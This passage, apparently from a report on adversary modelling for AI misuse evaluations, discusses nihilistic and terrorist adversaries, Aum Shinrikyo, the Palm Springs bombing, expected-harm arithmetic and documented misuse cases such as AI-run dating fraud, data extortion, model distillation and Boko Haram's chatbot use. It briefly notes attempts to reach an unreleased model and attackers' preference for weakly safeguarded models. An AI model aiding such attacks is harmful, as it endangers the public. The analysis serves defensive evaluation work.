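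Evaluators who publicize a weakness in an AI system face a similar problem, because the publicity may prompt the company to fix the weakness but may also inspire more people to exploit it. Suppose four people are trying to use a dangerous method with an AI system's help, and each has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.4. A widely reported test then leads the company to improve its safeguards, which cuts each person's chance to 5%. If the coverage also inspires ten more people to try, the expected number rises to 0.7. In this example, publicity reduces the expected number of successful attacks only if it attracts fewer than four new people.

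Nobody knows the real numbers, and they surely vary by method. The risk is greatest when a story names a specific method and makes it sound easy, impressive and new. An evaluator could give those details to the company privately and tell the public how often the safeguards failed, without describing the attacks that worked.

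## Adversaries who want destruction for its own sake

A nihilistic adversary wants destruction as an end in itself and, unlike an attacker who wants fame, doesn't need survivors to talk about them. A government can't negotiate with such a person, and newspapers can't frustrate their goal by withholding coverage. "Nihilistic" here describes the goal, not the philosophical belief that life has no purpose. Many people hold that belief, and very few of them want to hurt anyone.

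Adversaries who want destruction purely for its own sake are hard to find, but evaluators still worry about them because a single capable one might kill more people than all the other types of adversary combined.

### The doomsday button

*Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) imagines a world in which everyone has a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. If the button caused human extinction, the person pressing it would have to be willing to die and want everyone else dead. That rules out most governments and political groups, which need to survive to get what they want.

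Changing what the button does helps to separate the nihilistic adversary from four kinds of people who can look similar from outside.

| Adversary | What they want from destruction | A button they would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic believer | A purified world, or salvation for the faithful | One that leaves nobody saved |
| Accelerationist | A collapse that lets their own side take over | One that destroys their side too |
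| Person who wants to die and take others with them | Their own death, often with revenge | One that spares the people they blame |
| Member of an online group that prizes cruelty | Status, gratification, entertainment | One that nobody would know they had pressed |
| Nihilistic adversary | The destruction itself | None, if it destroys enough |

Many apocalyptic believers are no danger to outsiders. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) distinguishes believers who think they must bring about the end themselves from those who only prepare for it. Thirty-nine members of the American sect Heaven's Gate killed themselves in 1997 because they believed a spacecraft would collect them, but they attacked nobody else.

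What attackers expect to happen afterwards also limits their choice of weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. RISE had no use for a weapon that would leave the planet uninhabitable, whereas a nihilistic adversary might prefer one.

People who plan to die in an attack can sound as if they hate everyone. In December 2024, a 15-year-old girl killed two people at a school in Wisconsin and then herself. She had called humanity "filth," but Just Security's *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence* reports that her manifesto dealt almost entirely with personal and emotional reasons for the shooting. Her contempt for humanity doesn't show that she wanted to kill strangers on another continent.

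### The FBI's category

US officials apply the word "nihilistic" to a much wider group. According to a Lawfare podcast, the term "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) first appeared in court documents in March 2025, in the case of a teenager charged with killing his parents while plotting to assassinate President Trump. The FBI defines NVE as violence or threats in pursuit of political, social or religious goals that derive mainly from "a hatred of society at large" and a desire to make society collapse through indiscriminate chaos (Patel, 2026, *Statement of Kash Patel*). Patel, the FBI's director, ranked NVE and anarchist extremism as the greatest domestic extremist threats.

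Clifford (2026), in *'Nihilistic Violent Extremism' Isn't a Thing*, calls the term an oxymoron, because a nihilist sees no purpose in anything, while an extremist, by the government's definition, has political or social goals. He argues that the FBI has grouped very different people together because they use the same websites. Members of the network 764, for instance, blackmail children into producing sexual images, mostly for gratification and standing within the network. No Lives Matter, which the FBI puts in the same category, publicly broke with 764 in 2024 for not being committed enough to neo-Nazi accelerationism, the attempt to bring down society so that white supremacists can rule what is left.

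In their Just Security article, analysts from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue accept that nihilistic violence exists but find three faults in the FBI's definition of nihilistic violent extremism (NVE). The definition requires an ideological goal, which the attackers they consider nihilistic don't have. It includes hatred of society, which most extremists share, including jihadists and white supremacists. It also includes seeking society's collapse, which many movements use as a method of winning power. By the analysts' standard, the teenager in the first NVE case wasn't nihilistic, since he wrote in his manifesto that he hoped killing Trump would start a revolution and save the white race.

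Others object to the politics of the label. Klippenstein, in *Trump Agencies Fight War on Nihilism*, calls it a euphemism that draws attention away from right-wing violence and could apply to almost anyone. Another Just Security article argues that this criticism is overstated, noting that researchers had found more than two dozen earlier arrests that fit the category. Ware (2025), in *A Terrorism of Vengeance*, also defends the label, because many recent attackers, including school shooters, don't fit categories such as left-wing or right-wing.

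Ware is right that the older labels leave people out, but the FBI's category groups people who would stop for quite different reasons, and an adversary model needs to predict when someone will stop. An accelerationist might abandon an attack that would discredit white supremacists, while a member of 764 might lose interest if nobody was impressed. Members may also find the label rewarding, since Clifford has seen them boast that the FBI now ranks them alongside al-Qaida.

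The number of FBI cases is a poor guide to how many people want destruction for its own sake. IANS's *US: FBI reports 85 pc rise in 'nihilistic' extremism cases* (2026) reports more than 1,474 pending FBI investigations in November 2026. If the 85% rise applies to that total, the FBI had about 800 cases when the year began. But NCITE's *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025) cites an FBI figure of just over 350 investigations into the 764 network and similar groups in December 2025, so the two totals probably cover different sets of cases. The FBI also cautions that some people in these networks want sex, status or company.

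Independent counts have the same problem. PERIL, a research lab that studies extremism, had recorded 389 incidents by November 6, 2026. Its definition is fairly close to the nihilistic adversary because it covers people who think mass violence is worth pursuing even if it never improves society. However, PERIL also describes these people as motivated mainly by personal meaning, gratification and notoriety, and it counts crimes linked to a known group regardless of the offender's motive. Many of the people behind the 389 incidents may therefore be expressive adversaries.

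### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo is the usual example of a group that wanted to destroy the world and had the money to try. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. For *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), Yuki, Hough and colleagues interviewed former leaders about the sect's weapons programs. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* draws on their research to explain why the biological program failed.

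Aum began in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, first predicted an apocalypse that his followers could prevent, then one that only they would survive, and finally one that they should hasten. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary election, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won hardly any votes. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and offices in three other countries.

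Aum doesn't meet the strict definition of a nihilistic adversary. Asahara expected to emerge from the catastrophe as a new Christ, with his followers still alive, so he would not have wanted to kill everyone. He may have started out with a political goal, since he ran for parliament before he turned to mass murder. By the time the sect was making weapons, though, no government could have offered him anything he wanted. The sect had also given up on winning public support, a goal that restrains many political groups.

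The sect's biological program failed despite its money and educated staff. The man in charge had done doctoral work in virology and another senior member was a doctor, but they lacked practical experience with the kind of organism they were trying to grow. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, who led the interview project, says this work requires "a hands-on feel." The sect also avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared the police could trace a purchase. It apparently never obtained a dangerous strain, and several members who accidentally exposed themselves to the product did not fall ill.

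Bleek thinks Aum would have failed even with better material, because its production and dispersal methods were also crude. A more careful group could avoid some of these mistakes. Members had short attention spans and also spent time on plasma guns and earthquake machines.

The sect dismantled its weapons facilities after the arrest of three leaders in 1990, but it started again in 1992 and kept trying after further failures. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. About a dozen members of his inner circle carried out the crimes, and each crime made it harder for them to leave. A red team modeling such a group should expect it to return after months of silence, possibly seeking a different weapon.

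### The Palm Springs bombing

On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, 25, detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He killed himself, injured four other people and destroyed the building, but did not destroy any embryos. An FBI official said Bartkus had "nihilistic ideations," according to The Week's *Bombing of fertility clinic blamed on 'antinatalist'*.

In a recording quoted in OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025), Bartkus allegedly called himself "anti-life" and described fertility treatment as the epitome of the opposite view. He believed that nobody can consent to being born, life is suffering and it is better not to exist. The Just Security analysts therefore classify the attack as ideological, and they note that posts believed to be his called nihilists "sociopathic."

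Whether Bartkus fits the definition depends on how literally one reads "destruction as an end." He apparently wanted to prevent suffering, so destruction was a means. But only an end to all life would have fully achieved his aim. Closing every fertility clinic in the country would have achieved only a small part of it, because people would have gone on having children. His reasoning was more coherent than the label "nihilistic" suggests, but for predicting when he would stop, he resembles a nihilistic adversary more than a political group with a list of demands.

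He chose a symbolic target instead of the most crowded one he could find, and he appears to have tried to livestream the explosion, so he probably cared about an audience. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* (2025) describes a second man who allegedly shared his beliefs, sent him chemicals and stayed at his house for two weeks. They had met on fringe internet forums.

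According to the same press release, records from an AI chat app show that Bartkus researched explosives in January, almost four months before the attack. That timing suggests he was not acting on an impulse that a few days' delay would have ended. The records don't establish whether he learned anything he couldn't have found elsewhere.

### Who might want to end humanity

Torres's 2016 article lists five types of actor that might deliberately cause a global catastrophe: superintelligent AI, individuals or groups with idiosyncratic motives, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states. A superintelligent AI would itself be the adversary, so it belongs in a different threat model from a person misusing a chatbot. Rogue states are unlikely to seek human extinction because they want to survive.

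Torres found no notable religious group that wanted to destroy both the world and itself. Heaven's Gate wanted only its own members to die, and Aum wanted its members to live. Torres considered idiosyncratic individuals especially worrying because they are probably the most numerous.

Kallenborn and Ackerman add a philosophical motive, strong negative utilitarianism. This view holds that only reducing suffering matters, which could imply that painlessly ending all life would be a kindness. As of 2023, they knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted it. Two years later, Bartkus held beliefs that were at least very similar.

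Torres (2023) later proposed a separate classification by aim in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, because people with the same motive can want different outcomes. The table gives examples of the four aims from the older article and from Kallenborn and Ackerman, and lists what a red team could test for each.

| Aim | Example | What a red team could test |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | Pentti Linkola, a Finnish writer who said he would give his life if millions died | Whether the model keeps helping as the number of intended victims grows |
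| Destroy civilization | Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber," who wanted to end industrial society | Help with attacks on systems that many others depend on |
| Start a global war | Aum Shinrikyo | Help with deceiving governments about who attacked them |
| Cause human extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto calls humanity a "virus" | Help with the most extreme biological risks |

Someone with the third aim might never ask about a weapon. Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss attackers who try to provoke states into using their own arsenals, and others who sabotage efforts to prevent a disaster already on its way. A test that covers only chemistry and biology would miss both kinds of attacker.

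The evidence that these people would destroy civilization if they could is weak. Torres thinks the two students who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 plausibly would have, but they attacked their own school, apparently for revenge on bullies. Marvin Heemeyer, another of Torres's examples, drove an armored bulldozer through a Colorado town in 2004 after a zoning dispute. Some residents said he tried not to hurt anyone, and he was the only person who died. His attack gives little reason to think he would have wanted to end civilization. Manifestos about human extinction are also weak evidence, because writing one is much easier than acting on it.

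### Why rare adversaries could dominate expected harm

Even if very few people want mass destruction, they could account for most of the expected harm from misuse. The expected number of attacks in a year is

attacks = N × a

where N is the number of people with the aim and a is the share of them able to carry out an attack that year.

Suppose 1,000 people in the world want to kill as many others as possible, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a catastrophic attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks is 0.01 a year, or one a century. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 in 10,000 but leaves the number of people unchanged, the expected number rises to 0.1 a year, or one a decade. The chance of at least one attack within ten years rises from about 10% to about 63%.

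If each attack killed a million people, the average toll would rise from 10,000 deaths a year to 100,000. Now suppose 5,000 people want to commit a shooting for fame, and each year 2% of them do so and kill three people each, for a total of 300 deaths. Even if AI doubled the number of shootings, it would add only 300 deaths a year, compared with an average of 90,000 through the rare group. In almost every year, though, shootings would kill hundreds of people and catastrophic attacks would kill nobody.

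The same arithmetic can apply to people who are not nihilistic. Suppose 50 political groups could carry out a catastrophic attack, but their need for supporters restrains them enough that each has only a 1 in 500 chance of doing so in a given year. Together they would also cause 0.1 attacks a year on average. The argument shows that catastrophic capability matters, but whether nihilistic adversaries are the main danger depends on how reliable everyone else's restraint is.

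Accidents could matter more than deliberate attacks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) argues that if very dangerous technologies become widely accessible, tiny individual chances of a mistake would add up to near-certain disaster. *The map of agents which may create x-risks* concludes that at that point only the number of people with access would matter, not their motives. This is a good argument against relying on adversary models once millions of people can cause a catastrophe, but while only a few can, their motives still matter a great deal.

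### The wish and the ability

The calculation assumes that people who want mass destruction can seldom achieve it. Kallenborn and Ackerman give a plausible reason. Among eight billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly want to end humanity, but one person alone will struggle to do it. A group has more skills and money, but its members need to share the goal, and few ideologies would lead several people to believe that everyone should die.

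Recruiting is also dangerous for the plotter. Suppose he needs four skilled helpers, and 1 in 100 of the people he approaches would agree while 1 in 50 would call the police. He would have to approach about 400 people, and about 8 would report him. Aum avoided this risk by recruiting people to a religion first. Most of the members who worked in its weapons facilities probably didn't know what they were making.

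AI could replace some of those helpers, so that a plotter's ability depends less on how many people join him. A chatbot can explain a technique, check a plan and answer follow-up questions without the plotter having to win anyone over to his cause. Alexe (2026), in *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface*, adds that chatbots may make the early stages of a plot harder to notice. Intelligence agencies have traditionally watched for unusual purchases, the movements of trained people and suspicious laboratory activity, none of which a private conversation with a chatbot produces.

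Small improvements at every stage of a plot can raise its chance of success more than a large improvement at one stage. Suppose a plot must overcome four obstacles and has a 20% chance at each, or 0.16% overall. If AI raises the chance at one obstacle to 80%, the overall chance is four times as high. If AI raises the chance at every obstacle to 40%, the overall chance is 16 times as high. Evaluators who test only the hardest technical question could miss most of the increase.

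However, AI doesn't supply materials, equipment or manual skill, and Alexe emphasizes that these physical constraints remain. How much they limit AI's effect depends on whether the people who have the physical means already have the knowledge. Suppose that of 1,000 people who want mass destruction, 100 have the knowledge and 50 have access to a suitable laboratory. If the two are unrelated, about 5 people have both, and giving everyone the knowledge raises that number to 50. But people with access to laboratories are usually scientists. If 40 of the 50 already have the knowledge, AI raises the number only from 40 to 50.

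The tenfold increase in the earlier example is therefore an assumption. The novices in the biology trial by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues solved problems on a computer, and nobody can convert their gains in accuracy directly into the share of would-be killers who could carry out an attack.

### Few cases and uncertain estimates

The historical record is the most obvious reason for doubt. Alexe cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving the poison ricin since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists' ambition to end humanity has far exceeded their capability, and they consider the likelihood of success "extremely low" in the near to medium term.

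But a record without catastrophic attacks doesn't rule out a risk large enough to worry about. If the chance of such an attack were 1% a year, the world would have about a 61% chance of going 50 years without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance would be 95%. Fifty years without an attack is therefore only modest evidence for the lower figure. The record also comes mostly from a time when a plotter with a technical question had to find the answer in a book or ask someone who knew it. Kallenborn and Ackerman published their estimate in 2023, when AI systems were far weaker than they are now.

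Past failures show that the barriers worked, but Bleek warns that a failed attack may precede a more successful one. Aum, for example, kept trying and eventually killed people with a different weapon. Most of the ricin plotters may simply have chosen a bad method, and better advice could have changed that.

The lack of data is a harder objection to answer. Suppose one analyst thinks that 10 people in the world want mass destruction and that 1 in 10 million of them could achieve it in a given year. Another thinks that 10,000 people want it and that 1 in 10,000 could. The first expects one attack every million years and the second expects one every year, and no existing dataset can show which estimate is closer to the truth. If the assumed death toll is high enough, almost any guess at these numbers will seem to justify almost any precaution.

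Defenders of the argument can reply that a developer can learn something useful without knowing how many people want destruction for its own sake. If AI makes ten times as many of them able to act, the risk is ten times as high whether there are 10 of them or 10,000. Evaluators can't study the attack itself, but they can study parts of that increase by giving realistic tasks to participants of different skill levels. Deciding how much to spend on preventing the increase still requires some estimate of the original risk, because preventing a tenfold increase would not be worth much if the event were expected only once in a million years.

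## What recorded misuse of AI shows about goals

AI companies, police and researchers have recorded what many people tried to do with AI, though nobody can count the people who want mass destruction. In the best-documented cases, the people involved mostly wanted money or did work that would benefit a government. Expressive goals are harder to find in the records, and nihilistic ones hardly appear. How much this reveals about real adversaries depends on how each case was discovered.

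### Anthropic's threat report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (training one AI model on another's answers to copy its abilities). Anthropic chose the "most notable and novel" cases, so the number in each area doesn't show how common that kind of misuse is. The company lists the people involved as suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals seeking money, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals, and lists nobody who wanted mass casualties for their own sake.

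The fraud case fits the economic model of crime closely. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which AI personas posed as real people, and users paid for extra messages. During two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages for the personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 messages per person. The studio automated the repetitive work and paid people only where it needed a human to win a customer's trust, such as on video calls, which the personas couldn't make.

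Another set of cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One attacker claimed that two of the companies he had broken into and extorted had also paid him rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws. If so, he presumably cared more about the money than about the victims, since he was willing to earn it by reporting flaws as well as by exploiting them.

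Many other cases likely benefited governments. One Russian-speaking hacking operation planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organizations, most of them connected with Ukraine, and stole technology from drone manufacturers. Anthropic also found six cases of weapons-related work, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong.

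A government's goals in these projects are easier to guess than the goals of the people doing the work. The developers of a Russian drone swarm were probably freelancers, and eight of their nine accounts contained only ordinary freelance work. They claimed to have government funding. A freelancer might leave the project for a better-paid civilian job, but the government could then hire someone else. An evaluator would therefore need separate adversary models for the government and the developers, as with a sponsor and its proxy.

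The biological cases are the least informative about goals. Anthropic describes five cases of researchers using Claude to study viruses, venoms or toxins, work that could help either medicine or a weapons program. The company doesn't say that any of them intended harm. It was concerned partly because they concealed their identities or locations, and one asked Claude to keep descriptions of the substances vague in progress reports. But scientists in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude have to hide their location to use it, so concealment is only weak evidence of a harmful goal.

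Some scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic notes that the Soviet biological weapons program Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. The officials who direct such a program have the goal that matters, and a junior researcher's chatbot conversations may reveal nothing about their goal. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

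The seven areas also describe methods and effects, which are a poor guide to motives. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a distillation campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A company that copies a competitor's product probably wants a commercial advantage, so its goal is closer to the dating-app studio's than to a spy's, even though the campaign used false accounts on a scale that few criminals could match.

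### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample included only accounts with enough detail to match the activity to a standard catalog of hacking techniques. About 69% of the users had AI help them develop tools such as malware. Only 6.5% used it for "lateral movement," which means moving from one computer to others inside a victim's network.

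Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together components for the user's threat profile, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm. If they had multiplied the components, someone who clearly intends harm and builds working malware but has no known victim would score zero, whereas adding still flags the account. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase.

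The analysis sorts accounts by technique and risk, neither of which identifies a goal. An extortionist and a spy can use the same technique to break into the same server and copy the same files. They differ in what they do next, which Anthropic may not be able to see.

However, the analysis shows that skill is a poor substitute for a fuller description of the adversary. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score. This is a problem for safety policies that describe an adversary only as "low-skilled" or "medium-skilled."

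The selection method also favors people who did a lot. The median user in the sample used 16 different techniques. Someone who angrily asked for a virus and gave up when refused would probably have left too little detail to include. The 832 accounts are therefore better evidence about persistent attackers than about impulsive ones.

### Twelve violent plots

Criminal cases include people whom a study of hackers would miss. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *"Tell me how to make a bomb"* (2026) analyzes twelve violent plots in which the attackers used chatbots, focusing on AI's role in operations rather than propaganda.

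An early police account may reveal little about a suspect's goals. In August 2026, for example, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager suspected of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI. They said an extremist ideology had motivated him, but that leaves open whether he wanted to change a policy, impress other extremists, become famous or die. Each of these goals would lead to a different prediction about what might have stopped him.

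Researchers can't use these plots to estimate how often attackers turn to AI, because they chose the plots for involving AI. The use of a chatbot in a plot also doesn't show that it made a difference. Suppose half of all would-be attackers already use chatbots for everyday tasks. About 50 out of 100 plots would then probably involve a chatbot, even if none of the plotters needed one.

A person's requests to an AI can reveal more about his goals than the fact that he used one. Jaswant Singh Chail was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. His target was political, but his conversations with a companion suggest he may also have wanted approval or company. An evaluator who checked only whether the chatbot improved his chance of success would miss that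 possibility.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Interviews can reach people whose use of AI leaves no trace in court or company records. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in northeast Nigeria with two rival factions. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. According to HSToday's summary of her findings, *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members of both factions said they had used chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, to identify captured equipment, improve explosives, plan attacks and review what went wrong.

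The factions assigned this work to specialist units, which managed accounts on several platforms and passed advice to commanders. Foreign jihadists trained selected members in person. Ordinary fighters generally had to send their questions up the chain of command, so the leaders' goals probably determined most of the questions, at least while the leaders controlled access. This partly addresses the worry that a violent recruit will ask a chatbot for something his leaders don't want.

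Many of the questions fit a group that wants to keep fighting for political control. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60. He said the group learned with AI's help that 20 men would sometimes be enough, which would matter to a commander with limited manpower.

Other uses were less obviously sensible. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that one faction used AI to imitate motorcycle jumps from a film so that fighters could clear trenches. Eight men made the jump and 18 died in training. The goal may have been military, but the leaders misjudged the danger, and the appeal of a stunt may have influenced their choice.

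The two articles also describe the interest in mass-casualty weapons differently. HSToday reports that some former members were open to such weapons, while The Decoder quotes Juelich as writing that some said the group had previously considered them. A discussion within the organization would be more worrying than the attitudes of individuals. Both articles report that the group's use of AI remained conventional.

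The accounts come from 27 people who left the group and agreed to talk. They may misremember events, exaggerate the group's sophistication or credit AI for improvements that came from experience. Juelich didn't measure how much AI improved the group's capabilities, and she doesn't claim that it made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Still, detailed accounts from former members of two rival factions are fairly strong evidence that both used AI in their operations.

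### Has AI transformed terrorism?

There are good reasons to doubt that AI has transformed what terrorist groups can do. Such groups usually prefer tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. Many attackers used knives and vehicles while politicians warned about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction or devastating cyberattacks. Al-Qaida invested heavily in chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s, but never demonstrated a serious ability to use them. Nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization.

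AI can speed up research on a target, but terrorists could already find maps, photographs and official documents online. Even unlimited propaganda has to compete for attention with everything else people use AI to produce. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, therefore expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026). Overstating the danger can also do harm, as when fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

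The Boko Haram interviews contradict this argument less than they seem to. They are strong evidence against the common belief that jihadists are slow to adopt AI and use it mostly for propaganda, but a group can use a tool every day without becoming much more dangerous. To show a large change in capability, researchers would need to compare similar attacks with and without AI, or at least separate AI's effect from that of new weapons, training and experience.

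The skeptics' argument also has a weakness, because the absence of public evidence may mean little. A terrorist group posts propaganda online because it wants people to see it, but a commander in a remote camp who asks a chatbot about a failed raid has no reason to publish the conversation. Until a researcher interviews people who were there, "no evidence of operational use" could mean either that the group doesn't use AI or that no outsider has seen it do so.

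Small improvements in a group's effectiveness can also cause many deaths. Suppose a group carries out 100 attacks a year and kills five people in each. If AI helps it kill 10% more, 50 more people will die every year, even though the group's weapons and tactics haven't changed. Clara Broekaert and Colin P. Clarke, who study terrorist groups, reject both "narratives of pandemonium" and the assumption that AI will be used only for good. The evidence supports their position. Some groups use AI routinely in their operations, but nobody has shown that it has enabled a new kind of attack.

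### Sorting the cases by goal

The table classifies seven of the cases by the type of adversary that fits best. The classifications are inferences from the published evidence, and several could easily be wrong.

| Case | Best fit | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating-app studio | Profit-seeking | Charged people to talk to fake matches | Very little |
| Extortionist who sought an unreleased Claude model | Profit-seeking | Had tried to get $1.5–2.5 million for stolen data | May also have wanted the prestige of getting in |
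| Russian drone freelancers | Profit-seeking | Mostly did ordinary freelance work | Designed the drones for use in Ukraine and may support the war |
| French-speaking "hacktivist" | Strategic-political | Attacked parties, think tanks and media | Built a tool for exposing people's identities |
| Students in Hunan, China | Strategic-political, on a state's behalf | Gathered material that matched state intelligence priorities | May have wanted experience, money or a job |
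| Boko Haram | Strategic-political | Used AI to fight more efficiently | Members and leaders may want different things |
| Researchers in the biological cases | None | No stated intention to cause harm | Their institutions' goals are unknown |

The hacktivist is the hardest to classify as political or expressive. Working alone in spring 2026, this person stole about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including information about people's political opinions, and built a search engine for exposing individuals. The goal could be strategic, to intimidate opponents until they leave politics, or expressive, to get satisfaction from punishing them or to show other activists what one person can do. The best evidence would be how the hacktivist responded if the targets gave in or if nobody noticed the attack.

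The Hunan operation looked like state espionage, and Anthropic describes it that way. Its roughly 50 targets included government agencies in several countries. But two of the operators were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group also concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, which is odd if its main purpose was to spy on foreign governments. The student looking for work may have taken part in the operation partly to build his résumé. A job offer might then end his private hacking, or it might just give him a salary for doing more of it.

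The extortionist's case shows how a goal can change. After breaking into hotel-booking and financial companies, he attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. He tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. He might have planned to sell access or use the model to commit more profitable crimes. But if he was willing to spend more on getting the model than he could earn from it, he would no longer fit the profit-seeking type well.

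None of the seven cases fits the nihilistic type. The Palm Springs bomber comes closer, but his use of an AI chat app became public through a criminal case rather than a company's threat report.

### What the records leave out

A developer can see only what people do with its own products. Anthropic can't see what a Claude user asks ChatGPT unless another company shares the information, as AI companies sometimes do. It is even less likely to see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. One Chinese user in the weapons cases connected his targeting software to a model he ran himself, and Anthropic knows this only because he also used Claude.

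The cases a developer finds also depend on where it looks. Anthropic found the weapons projects by investigating suspected weapons development, which it describes as a new category since its previous report in November 2025. The number of such projects may have grown, but a developer that starts looking for them will find more even if the number stays the same.

Choosing notable cases for publication further distorts how common each kind of misuse appears. Suppose a company finds 1,000 fraudsters and five spies, and publishes the three most interesting cases of each. Readers will see as many spies as fraudsters, although the company found 200 times as many fraudsters. Anthropic warns that its cases aren't typical, so an evaluator can use them to learn what adversaries do but not to decide how many testers should play spies.

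Some goals also leave clearer evidence than others. An extortionist has to tell the victim how much to pay, which makes the profit motive obvious. A teenager who requests malware to impress his friends may tell only them why, so the developer sees just the request. The records therefore probably undercount expressive adversaries. They may also overcount political ones, because investigators often learn a user's country and targets long before they learn his private reasons.

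A developer can misjudge a user's goal even when the user clearly asks for help with an attack. The GAO investigators who posed as attackers did not want to hurt anyone, but a developer that didn't know about the test could have recorded them as would-be terrorists.

The rarest adversaries are the hardest to learn about from these records. Suppose 1 in 100,000 people who misuse AI wants mass destruction. A random sample of 832 would have less than a 1% chance of including one of them. If the true figure were 1 in 300, the sample would still have about a 6% chance of including none. But if a million people misused AI in a year, 1 in 100,000 would mean ten people who wanted mass destruction. Such people could therefore pose a serious danger even if none of them appear in the records.

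Forecasts about catastrophic attacks have to rely on expert judgment instead. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. It acknowledges that the effect could be smaller or much larger than estimated, and that it is especially uncertain for biological attacks.

### Predicting the first major attack

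The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) tries to anticipate an attack that hasn't happened. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out what led to it. The paper, whose authors include Juelich and the computer scientist Stephen Casper, makes nine falsifiable predictions and describes two hypothetical attacks.

Casper, interviewed in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), defines a major event as a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The word "terrorist" excludes most profit-seeking adversaries. A ransomware gang that wanted only the ransom could cause $2 billion in damage without meeting the definition.

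Casper expects biological, chemical or cyber methods to be the main routes to such an event. The method used would be evidence about the attacker's goal. A contagious disease would be a strange choice for a political group that needs to protect its supporters and be able to stop the harm. Suppose investigators first think the attacker is four times as likely to have a political goal as to want destruction for its own sake. If nihilistic adversaries are 20 times as likely as political ones to choose a contagious disease, its use would change the odds to five to one in favor of a nihilistic goal.

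The goal behind a chemical attack would be harder to infer because the harm usually stays near the place of release. A political group could use one against an enemy, and an apocalyptic sect could use one as Aum did. In a cyberattack, the target would probably be a better clue to the goal than the method would. Shutting down one ministry's computers suggests a political dispute, whereas damaging hospitals and power companies in many countries suggests either a much broader goal or malware that spread further than the attacker intended.

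Casper also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed model (one available only through the developer's service). This prediction concerns the attacker's opportunities more than his goal. A fame-seeker, a political group and someone who wants everyone to die could all pick the model that refuses least. Choosing an open-weight model might indicate patience or fear of discovery, or only that the attacker already had a copy.

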